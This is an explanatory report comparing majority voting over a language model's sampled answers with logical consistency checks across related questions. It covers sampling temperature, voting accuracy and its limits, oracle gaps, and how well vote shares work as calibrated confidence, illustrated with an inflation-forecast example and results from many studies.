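# Majority voting over a model's answers and consistency checks across related questions: what each shows

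## Two procedures called consistency

A language model may give different answers when asked the same question more than once. Researchers and developers compare a model's answers in two ways and call both consistency. In majority voting, they ask the model one question many times and keep the most common answer. In a consistency check, they ask it several logically connected questions and look for answers that cannot all be right. This check can only prove that at least one answer is wrong, not which one.

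### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes its response in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Before each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same response every time. Sampling picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities to pieces of a line of length one. Sampling picks the piece where a randomly thrown dart lands, while greedy decoding picks the longest piece.

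A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. If z(t) is the score of token t and T the temperature, the probability of t, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula, is

p(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose only "yes" and "no" are in play, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the split becomes 94 to 6, and at T = 2 it becomes 67 to 33. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and as T grows without limit, every token becomes equally likely. At any temperature above zero even a very odd token keeps some chance, and the chances add up. With a 3% chance of an implausible token at each step, a response of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain one, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on it.

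Most of those tokens usually belong to the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, give the example of a car park with three cars in it when two more arrive. The model writes that there were three cars, that two more came and that 3 + 2 = 5 before answering "5". Two samples, meaning two complete responses to the same question, can therefore reason differently, and they may or may not reach the same answer.

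For many purposes only the final answer matters. A model's answer distribution is the probability of each final answer it could give to one fixed prompt under fixed sampling settings. Computing it exactly would mean adding up, for each answer, the probabilities of all the chains of thought that lead to it. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) points out that there are far too many chains for this, so in practice people draw samples and count the answers. As the number of samples grows, the fraction that give the most common answer approaches that answer's true probability. A lower temperature tends to raise this fraction, so an agreement figure means little without the temperature.

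### Answers nobody can check yet

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone can know it yet. For school arithmetic, it is in the answer key. For a forecast, it becomes known later. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), for example, publishes 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. Sometimes the ground truth never becomes known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a prediction that a suspect will reoffend, which nobody can verify if the court keeps the suspect in jail.

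Policy advice is at least as hard to check, because a government never sees what would have happened under the policy it didn't choose. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the missing outcomes. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models on law proposals from the Romanian parliament, using the official explanatory memoranda as ground truth. These memoranda record the official case for a law but don't show whether the law worked. According to *GPS-Bench* (2026), people mostly judge language models' simulations of political decisions by how plausible they look rather than by what happened.

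Majority voting and consistency checks are appealing because both can be run today on the model's own answers, without ground truth.

### One forecast, asked two ways

In an invented example, an official wants to know whether her country's inflation will be below 3% in 2028. She asks a model 40 times, each in a fresh conversation and at a temperature above zero. The final answer is yes in 36 samples and no in 4. Majority voting over samples therefore returns "yes", with a vote share of 36/40, or 90%.

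She then asks for probabilities, one question at a time. The model gives 70% for inflation "below 3%" and 60% for "below 4%". These can't both be right, because any inflation rate below 3% is also below 4%, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first. Paleka and colleagues call the broken rule Consequence: if P implies Q, the forecast for P may not exceed the forecast for Q.

The check shows her that at least one of the two numbers is wrong, but it doesn't show which one or give her a forecast to use. She could remove the conflict by raising the 60% to 75% or by lowering the 70% to 50%, but these changes would leave her with quite different views of the 3% target.

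If inflation in 2028 turns out to be 2.5%, the vote was right, and if it turns out to be 3.5%, the vote was wrong, even though the majority was 90% in either case. The answers of 70% and 60% conflict whatever inflation turns out to be, and she could have found that conflict on the day she asked.

The 90% is a share of responses, while the 70% is a figure written inside one response, so the difference between them is not another contradiction. A forecaster who always put the chance at exactly 70%, and said yes whenever the chance was above half, would say yes 40 times out of 40.

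| | Majority voting over samples | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The question and the sampling settings | The model and the rule that correct answers must satisfy |
| What varies | The random draw, and with it the chain of thought | The question |
| What is compared | Final answers to one question, by counting them | Answers to different questions, against the rule |
| What comes out | An answer, with its vote share | A detected fault, or no fault found |
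| In the example | "Yes", 36 of 40 | 70% for "below 3%" exceeds 60% for "below 4%" |

The two procedures are slightly less separate than the table suggests. The 4 no answers contradict the 36 yes answers, so repeated sampling does turn up answers that cannot all be right. It could be described as the most trivial consistency check, in which the "related" questions are identical and the answers must match. But majority voting returns the most common answer without reporting the conflict as a fault. And a model that passed this check perfectly, with 40 yeses out of 40, could still give 70% and 60% for the pair of probabilities, because none of the 40 samples included the question about 4%.

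Randomness also affects consistency checks. The 70% and the 60% each came from a single sample, and a second sample might have produced 66% and 67%. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster's numbers are never perfectly stable from run to run, and that an election model can still be useful if it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. How much weight the official should give her ten-point gap depends on how much each number varies when she repeats its question.

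### How one word came to cover both

The logical sense of "consistency" seems to be the older one in this literature. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues already used the term for a model's ability to give the same answer to differently worded versions of one question. In 2022, Jang and colleagues added further logical rules, such as requiring opposite verdicts for a statement and its negation.

Also in 2022, Wang and colleagues gave the name "self-consistency" to a way of extracting answers from a model. They sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, counted only the final answers, and returned the most common one, which they called the most "consistent". Their related-work section lists earlier findings that models contradict themselves in conversation, in explanations and in factual recall, and then says that their own paper concerns "a slightly different notion" of consistency. The difference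 is more than slight. The earlier researchers wanted to know whether a model's answers fit together, whereas Wang and colleagues used agreement among answers to one question to get more questions right. Their method worked well on the arithmetic and commonsense tests they tried, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, still defines self-consistency as a majority vote over final answers.

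Later in 2022, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues still used "self-consistency" in the other sense, for answers that imply compatible beliefs about the world, in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. Their example is a question-answering model that said a sparrow is a bird and a bird has feet, but a sparrow does not have feet.

*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest case of the logical sense. It describes self-consistency as the requirement that no two statements by a system contradict each other. Its formal definition is narrower and requires that a model's responses to two prompts mean the same thing whenever the prompts do. For example, if a model names a certain film as the best of 2022, it should give the same running time whether someone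 asks about "the best movie of 2022" or uses the film's title. Wang and colleagues do not appear in the paper's reference list.

This paper helps distinguish the two senses of consistency because its definition assumes greedy decoding, which involves no sampling. Barring technical noise, a model that decodes greedily gives 40 identical answers when asked the same question 40 times, a perfect score by the standard of voting. Repeating a question therefore cannot reveal the kind of failure that Chen and colleagues found when they took nested arithmetic expressions, replaced one part with the model's own answer to that part, and checked whether the total stayed the same. To pass, the model also had to get the replaced part right, and GPT-4 as it stood in mid-2023 passed less than half the time.

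Fluri and colleagues distinguish the two senses of consistency in one paper. They call a randomised model "self-inconsistent" when repeated calls with the same input give conflicting outputs, citing Wang and colleagues for the term, and note that averaging over several outputs reduces the problem. Their main subject is conflicts between answers to different questions. To check whether randomness alone explained these conflicts, they reran their rewording test but asked the exact same question four times instead of rewording it. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations, and averaging would not be expected to remove the rest.

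*ConMeC* (2025) is less careful to separate the two procedures. The paper presents a dataset for testing whether models recognise nouns that stand in for something else. It notes that models can contradict themselves when prompts are similar or equivalent in meaning, and adopts a majority vote over several runs as the remedy. Such a vote makes the answer to each prompt more stable, but it doesn't make the answers to different prompts agree. It could consistently produce one answer for the first wording and the opposite answer for the second.

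In *Consistency in Language Models*, a survey of the field, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) call the terminology "often confusing" and find no agreed definition. They make the distinction that matters here, between giving a model related prompts and drawing many outputs from the same prompt. But they also describe self-consistency, citing Wang and colleagues, as agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer. This is a third meaning, and the voting method does not test for it because it compares only the final answers. In one example from Wang and colleagues' paper, a sample gets the populations of two towns called Albany slightly wrong but still correctly identifies the larger one. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) adds a fourth meaning, which is whether a model that produces an example of a concept applies the concept the same way when it evaluates that example.

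Because "self-consistency" has so many meanings, this report uses the term only in paper titles. It calls the method of Wang and colleagues majority voting over samples, and the fraction of samples that give the winning answer the vote share. A consistency check is a set of related questions together with a rule that their correct answers must satisfy, and a set of answers that breaks the rule is a violation. Answers are coherent if they could all be correct together, and probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Coherent answers can still be false, as with the model that Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) imagine in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, whose statements all fit a world in which all countries lie at the North Pole and each covers one square metre.

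The term "self-consistent error" is too well established to replace. It means a wrong answer that a model repeats in most or all of its samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires 15 samples and the greedy response to all give the same wrong answer. The term belongs on the voting side of the table, since an error can be self-consistent whether or not it fits with the model's answers to other questions.

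## Majority voting over sampled answers

In the inflation example, 36 of 40 samples answered yes, and majority voting returned "yes". The procedure has five steps.

1. Write one prompt that asks the model to reason before it answers. Wang and colleagues put worked examples with hand-written reasoning in front of each question, eight of them for arithmetic.
2. Draw m samples from that prompt at a temperature above zero. Each sample starts afresh, so none can build on another.
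3. Extract the final answer from each sample and throw away the rest of the text.
4. Count how many samples gave each answer.
5. Return the answer with the highest count.

If aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, the vote returns

â = argmax over a of Σ 1(aᵢ = a),

where the sum runs over the m samples. The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i gave answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is a count, and "argmax" picks the answer with the largest count. The word "majority" is a little loose. With three or more possible answers, the winner may have well under half of the votes.

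Most of the practical difficulty is in the third step. Wang and colleagues extracted each answer by searching for the words "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, taking the first number after them. This works when answers come from a fixed set. Two paragraphs of policy advice will almost never match word for word, so voting on them requires a rule for deciding when they count as the same answer.

Even in mathematics, the rule for extracting answers greatly affects voting accuracy. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, applied two rules to the same stored responses from a small mathematics model. With a proper mathematical parser, voting accuracy was 54.9%. When they kept only the last boxed expression, 36.5% of the responses had no usable answer and accuracy fell to 37.4%. Accuracy also depends on whether unusable responses count as abstentions or as votes for one shared wrong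 answer. On one older collection, where 23% of responses were unusable, this choice changed accuracy by up to 49 points.

### Marginalising out the reasoning

Wang and colleagues describe the counting step as "marginalizing out" the chains of thought. The phrase comes from probability theory, where it means summing over whatever is of no interest. If P(r, a) is the probability that a sample contains the chain of thought r and the final answer a, the answer distribution is

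P(a) = Σ P(r, a), summed over every chain r.

Suppose a model is working out how much a farmer earns from her eggs. One chain of thought has a probability of 10% and ends in the wrong answer, $26. Nine other chains have a probability of 6% each and all end in the correct answer, $18, giving it a total probability of 54%. The remaining 36% is spread thinly over many other answers. The most probable single response ends in $26, but a majority vote over enough samples will select $18 because it is the most probable answer.

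*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) calls the vote a "Monte Carlo estimator", meaning an estimate made from random draws. The vote estimates the model's own answer distribution. The paper says the samples approach the "true distribution", which means the answers the model would produce over infinitely many samples, not what is true in the world. If the model's most probable answer is false, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to select it.

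The egg example also suggests why voting can do better than beam search, an older method. Beam search extends several partial responses at once, keeps only the most probable ones at each step, and returns a single highly probable response. In the example, it would tend to return the $26 answer. Wang and colleagues report that voting significantly outperformed beam search in their experiments.

*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, using a beam search that scored whole reasoning steps rather than tokens. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.6% with voting, 68.7% with beam search and 69.7% with a single chain of thought. The stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84.4% with voting and 81.5% with beam search, but a single chain of thought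 did about as well as voting, at 84.8%.

The vote compares only final answers, so a sample that reaches its answer through bad arithmetic counts as much as one with correct reasoning. If the official reads the explanation in one of her 36 yes samples, she sees only that sample's reasoning. The other 35 may reach yes for different reasons, some of which may contradict it.

### The results of 2022

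Wang and colleagues tested voting on four models: UL2, LaMDA, GPT-3 and PaLM. UL2, the smallest, had 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and PaLM, the largest, had 540 billion. The researchers drew 40 samples per question, repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results. They compared voting with a single chain of thought produced by greedy decoding.

Majority voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%, and UL2's from 4.1% to 7.3%. Gains on commonsense questions were mostly smaller. PaLM rose from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 85.2% to 88.7% on the harder part of a school science test. It gained about six points on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts. Voting did not help UL2 on a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words, where it scored zero both before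 and after.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that voting works because correct chains of thought, even when they vary, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. This is plausible for arithmetic, where two mistakes will often produce two different numbers. It is much less plausible for questions on which many people share a misconception, because wrong answers may agree with each other as often as correct ones do.

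### When the vote finds the correct answer

With enough samples, the vote returns the model's most probable answer, so, barring exact ties, it is right if the correct answer is the most probable one and wrong otherwise. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* and define a question's difficulty as the probability of the most likely wrong answer minus the probability of the correct one. As votes accumulate, accuracy approaches 100% on questions where this difference is negative, which they call easy, and zero on questions where it is positive, which they call hard.

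The correct answer can win a majority vote with a probability below 50%, as long as it is the most common answer. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, voting will select the correct one with enough samples. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, voting will select the wrong one.

Gui and colleagues work out how large this difference can be. They imagine 20 stored responses to a question, eight of them correct, and draw nine at random for a vote. If the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, the vote is correct 20.5% of the time. If they all give different answers, it is correct 97.8% of the time. Both cases look the same in a log that records only whether each response was right or wrong, so we can't tell from such a log how well voting would have worked.

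When a question has only two possible answers, the wrong responses have to agree, and the correct answer does need more than 50%. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p. A vote of three is correct if all three samples are correct or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

At p = 60% this gives 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%, and five votes give 68.3%. At p = 40% voting lowers the probability instead, to 35.2% with three votes and 31.7% with five. This is the calculation behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions by independent voters.

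### More votes can lower accuracy

A test usually contains both kinds of question. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on six out of ten questions and 40% of the time on the other four.

| Votes | Accuracy where p = 85% | Accuracy where p = 40% | Accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
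| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 70.3% |

Accuracy on the whole test peaks at five votes. By 41 votes it has fallen to about 64%, lower than with a single sample, and with more votes it keeps falling towards 60%, the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct.

Two additional votes can change the outcome only if the votes so far are split as closely as possible, such as three to two. After an odd number of votes K, the chance of such a split is proportional to [p(1 − p)] raised to the power (K − 1)/2. Since p(1 − p) is 0.1275 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones, close splits become rare much faster among the easy questions. The peak comes early because almost all the available gain on the easy questions arrives within the first few votes, while further votes keep lowering accuracy on the hard ones.

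Chen, Davis and colleagues turn this into a formula for the best number of votes in a two-answer mixture that rises and then falls. If α is the share of easy questions, p₁ the accuracy of one sample on them and p₂ its accuracy on the hard questions, the best number is approximately

K* = 2 · ln[ (α/(1 − α)) · (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ].

For the mixture in the table, K* is 5.2, which agrees with the peak at five. The formula helps little with a question nobody can check yet, because it uses α, p₁ and p₂, and estimating those requires questions with known answers.

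Taking more samples can lower accuracy on a test, as the table shows. With two possible answers and an odd number of votes, however, it never lowers accuracy on a question that the model gets right more than half the time.

Chen, Davis and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 on several multiple-choice tests, including 500 claims from AVERITEC, a fact-checking dataset with four possible verdicts. Accuracy on AVERITEC again rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. On one of the hard claims, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over many answers is nearly always wrong on that claim. In a simulated test with single-sample accuracies of 65% and 10%, accuracy instead fell at first and then rose.

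The effect also appears in models newer than GPT-3.5. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, from two small models not specially trained to reason. Compared with a single sample, a 64-sample vote lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

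These results are compatible because voting can lower accuracy slightly on many questions and raise it a lot on a few, which can average out to a modest improvement. If a model gets a question right 5% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most five points, and it does lower it by nearly that much. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time and its errors are scattered, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 60 points. So "voting hurts on most questions" accurately describes Bahuguna's result, but the models would probably have got many of those questions wrong without voting.

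### Gains for recent reasoning models

By 2025, most leading models were reasoning models, which are trained to produce long chains of thought before answering. Majority voting usually improves their accuracy much less than it improved PaLM's.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares the first of five sampled answers with a majority vote over all five on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The frontier models gave the same answer in all five samples on 89% to 95% of the questions. When they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option all five times, which voting can't correct. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 answers and made none wrong, a gain of 1.7 percentage points. Small models were unanimous on only 35% to 45% of questions and gained 3.9 to 4.9 points, but voting changed many of their answers from right to wrong as well as from wrong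 to right. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it corrected 98 answers and made 58 wrong.

SuperGPQA is considerably harder than the LSAT for the models that Gui and colleagues examined, a recent Qwen reasoning model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. With nine votes, their accuracy ranged from 39% to 66%, which left plenty of room to improve. Going from 9 votes to 17 added between 0.19 and 0.56 points. This comparison leaves out whatever the first nine votes contributed, but it suggests that nearly doubling the number of samples after that adds very little.

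Voting could help reasoning models less because they make fewer errors to correct and because those errors may be more concentrated on a single wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tries to separate these two effects. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help the non-reasoning models three times as much as the reasoning models. But the non-reasoning models also had 2.7 times as many questions on which a vote could make a difference, because they were wrong more often. The paper finds that the reasoning models' errors were more concentrated, but it does not claim that this measurably reduced the benefit of voting. Its best measure of that effect pointed in the expected direction, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.10).

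*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also finds that gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes declines at high sample counts. It suggests that additional samples add noise on problems the model had already solved. That explanation seems unnecessary, because a few hard questions are enough to produce the decline, and more votes make the result less noisy when the correct answer is the most probable one.

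Voting also adds little when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of actions such as web searches. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports gains of zero to two points. It attributes the small gains to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person at the second step, which keep the agent on the wrong course for the rest of the task.

PaLM's 18-point gain on GSM8K is therefore a poor guide to how much voting will help a current model. It is more reasonable to expect a gain of one or two points for a strong model on questions it mostly gets right. The largest exception in this group of studies is also on GSM8K.

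### Whether voting improves the reasoning

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, gave 100 GSM8K problems to four models and compared 1, 5 and 20 samples to see how voting affects accuracy and whether it makes the reasoning more faithful. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer, and unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer without it.

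To test this, he asked each model for only the final number and compared it with the answer at the end of each chain of thought. He scored a chain 0 if the two matched, on the grounds that the reasoning had made no difference, and 1 if they differed. The faithfulness figure is the average of these scores.

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
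| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Of the eight accuracy comparisons between voting and a single sample, only GPT-5.2's gain at five samples was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The fall in Claude's accuracy could easily be due to chance. The starting scores are also suspiciously low for grade-school problems on which DeepSeek scored 98%. Mehta capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and his program took the last number in a response when it found no clearly marked answer, so it may have misread some of the responses counted as errors. If so, part of GPT-5.2's gain may come from outvoting misread responses.

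Claude's faithfulness jumps from 0.27 to 0.89. Mehta suggests that being forced to produce several chains of thought makes the model overthink and second-guess answers that were right at first. This explanation doesn't fit the procedure. His count of calls implies a separate request for every sample, so the model can't see its first two chains of thought when it writes the third, and it can't know that there will be five.

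For the same reason, the faithfulness score shouldn't depend on the number of samples. It is an average over individual chains, and drawing more chains from the same distribution makes the average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini results roughly fit this. Claude's score changed by much more than its confidence intervals, which are only about eight points wide, would explain, which suggests that something else differed between the runs. The accuracy of 74.3% also suggests this, since no whole number of correct answers out of 100 gives that figure.

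Another problem with Mehta's test is that a model able to do an easy sum without writing anything down will give the same number both times and score 0, even if its written reasoning accurately describes the sum. Mehta acknowledges that the test measures whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it was sound. This evidence gives no good reason to think that voting makes reasoning more faithful, and neither does the procedure itself, because voting selects an answer without changing the chains.

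### Correct answers that lose the vote

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, asked a small Llama model 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*. Stephen King received 47 votes and Dean Koontz, the actual author, received 42, so the vote returned the wrong answer.

Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing the vote with an oracle, an imaginary selector that holds the answer key and picks a correct sample whenever there is one. If each sample is correct with probability p, the oracle succeeds on m samples with probability

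1 − (1 − p)^m.

For a two-answer question with p = 40%, the oracle scores 92.2% with five samples and the vote scores 31.7%. On the mixed test described above, the oracle would score about 97% with five samples and the vote 71%, a difference of 26 points called the oracle gap.

In the case of *Intensity*, it is reasonable to read the gap as knowledge that the model has but majority voting doesn't recover, because King's small lead could easily be due to chance. If the model were equally likely to name either man, one of them would lead by five votes or more in over half of such experiments.

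However, the oracle score generally counts lucky guesses too. A program that picks at random among four options will choose the correct one at least once in 16 tries about 99% of the time. An oracle score therefore means less when there are fewer possible answers or more samples.

Closing the gap requires a way to tell good samples from bad ones without the answer key. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole response, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with this weighting and 74.4% without it, because the model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all its responses. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports a much larger trial of seven methods that weight votes by the model's confidence, across eight models and five tests. None improved on plain majority voting after correction for the number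 of comparisons. The weights almost never changed the winning answer, and when they did, the new answer was right 56.3% of the time.

Marina and colleagues had more success by training a small separate program to rank the candidate answers. It used five features, including how close each answer's vote count was to the leader's and how similar in meaning the answer was to the others. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and works, the ranker did better with 18 samples than a plain vote did with 99. On competition mathematics, it did only about as well as the existing methods.

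The ranker was trained on questions with known correct answers, which voting doesn't need. To use a ranker like this for her inflation forecast, the official would first need a set of similar forecasts whose outcomes were already known.

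## Vote share as a measure of the model's confidence

When the official asked the model whether inflation would be below 3%, 36 of 40 samples answered yes, a vote share of 90%. This share estimates how often the model would answer yes if she kept asking, not the chance that inflation will be below 3%.

### What the vote share estimates

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, define the quantity behind the vote share. If x is the prompt, a an answer and A′ the final answer of a fresh sample, the true share of a is

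s(x, a) = P(A′ ≡ a | x),

where ≡ means that the two answers match under the chosen matching rule. This is the answer's probability in the answer distribution, so it belongs to one model, one prompt and one set of sampling settings.

The vote share in m samples is a random estimate of s, with a standard error of

√( s(1 − s) / m ).

If the true vote share is 90%, the standard error with 40 samples is 4.7 percentage points. When 36 of the 40 samples agree, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 77% to 96%. The standard error falls to 2.4 points with 160 samples and to about half a point with 4,000.

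In a small vote, the winner's share also tends to be too high, because the winner is whichever answer happened to come out ahead. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, the winning answer gets 69% of the votes on average in a vote of five, and still 56% in a vote of 40.

More samples reduce both of these errors. But they do nothing about the difference between the true share and the chance that the answer is correct. Zollo and colleagues separate the two with an inequality. Let C be a confidence score, S the true share of the answer that received it, and Z equal to 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

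|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|,

where E[… | C] is an average over all answers with the score C. The left side is the distance between the score and the actual success rate. When the score is a vote share, the first term on the right is the error in estimating the true share, and it approaches zero as samples accumulate. The second term compares how often the model gives its answers with how often those answers are correct, and extra samples don't make it any smaller.

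### Stated confidence and token probabilities

When the official asked for a probability, the model wrote "70%". This stated confidence appears in the text of one response and need not match the vote share. For example, the forecaster who always puts the chance at 70% always says yes, so the vote share for yes is 100%.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of that exact wording, which is different from the answer's vote share. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one wording understates how often the model gives Paris as its answer.

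Looking only at the final answer's tokens tends to create the opposite problem. Once a chain of thought has concluded that inflation will stay below 3%, the token "yes" is almost certain to follow. If the chain in another sample reaches the other conclusion, "no" is almost certain to follow, so both answers would get probabilities close to 100% even though the model's answers are split. The vote share avoids these problems because it counts answers across many wordings and chains.

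Another common score is P(True). Researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to compare vote share, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. He measured how well each score ranked correct answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is none. Vote share scored 0.31, stated confidence 0.21 and P(True) 0.19. These differences are well within the margin of error, and only 39 of the 50 questions produced a usable stated confidence. All three scores were weak, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer one to the others.

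### When a vote share predicts correctness

On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that the percentage of sampled answers that matched the most common one was highly correlated with accuracy. They proposed treating low agreement as a sign that the model has low confidence in its answer.

A correlation doesn't tell the official what 90% means, however. Answers with a vote share of 90% could be right 70% of the time and answers with 60% right 40% of the time, and the correlation would still be strong. To use the share directly as a probability, she needs it to be calibrated:

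P(correct | vote share = v) = v, for every v.

If the vote share isn't calibrated, she can use questions with known answers to convert it to a probability of being right. Suppose she takes 200 old yes-or-no forecasting questions, samples 40 answers to each, and finds 50 questions with a vote share between 85% and 95%. If the winning answer was right on 31 of those 50, she should read a vote share of about 90% as a 62% chance of being right, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

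This conversion works only if the new question resembles the old ones. If the 200 forecasts came from a decade of low and stable inflation, she can learn little from them about a year that follows an energy shock. She also needs to choose events that happened after the model's training data ends. Otherwise the model may have learned the outcomes in training, and its record will overstate how well it forecasts.

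Nakkiran and colleagues tested the calibration of vote shares in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of answer. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and grouped answers with the same meaning. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident, meaning their vote shares were higher than their accuracy.

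The paper's explanation starts from how base models learn. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would reduce the penalty, and training should find this improvement if it is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it is easy when the model can predict its own answer distribution before it writes the first token. They prove parts of this account and conjecture the rest.

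A long chain of thought breaks that condition, because the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't yet written. Base models that reasoned through the GSM8K problems were underconfident, since their most common answer was almost always right but its share was well below 100%. Instruction-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems. An official who calibrated such a model on GSM8K would have adjusted its vote shares in the wrong direction on the harder set.

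Zollo and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with vote share in reasoning models, across 36 combinations of model and question set, using nine open models on mathematics and general knowledge. To avoid sampling many responses to each new question, they trained a predictor that estimates the vote share from a single response. Its training data were comparisons between pairs of responses, pooled over many questions. A second response matches the first one's answer with probability equal to that answer's true vote share, so each comparison gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the share. They prove that the predictor's calibration error relative to the true share shrinks as the number of questions grows, assuming that future questions come from the same distribution as those used for calibration. The proof does not cover whether the answers are correct.

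*CALIBER* (2026) tests what happens when that assumption fails, although for a different kind of score. It describes a training method that produces confidence estimates before and after a model reasons. When the model was trained on mathematics and tested on science and trivia questions, its estimates were better calibrated than those from competing methods but still differed noticeably from the actual success rates.

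Vote share can be used to decide when to stop sampling, even if it doesn't predict correctness. A large early lead is good evidence that further votes won't change the winner. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with no increase in errors.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers written as sentences by meaning, so that answers with the same meaning count as a match. They then measure how spread out the answers are across the groups.

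They drew ten samples for each question at a temperature of 1. A language model then judged whether one answer implied another in the context of the question, and answers that implied each other went into the same group. The semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the groups c.

In the simplest version, P(c) is the fraction of samples in group c. The entropy is zero if all the samples mean the same thing, 0.33 for the official's split of 36 to 4, and 0.69 for an even split between two answers.

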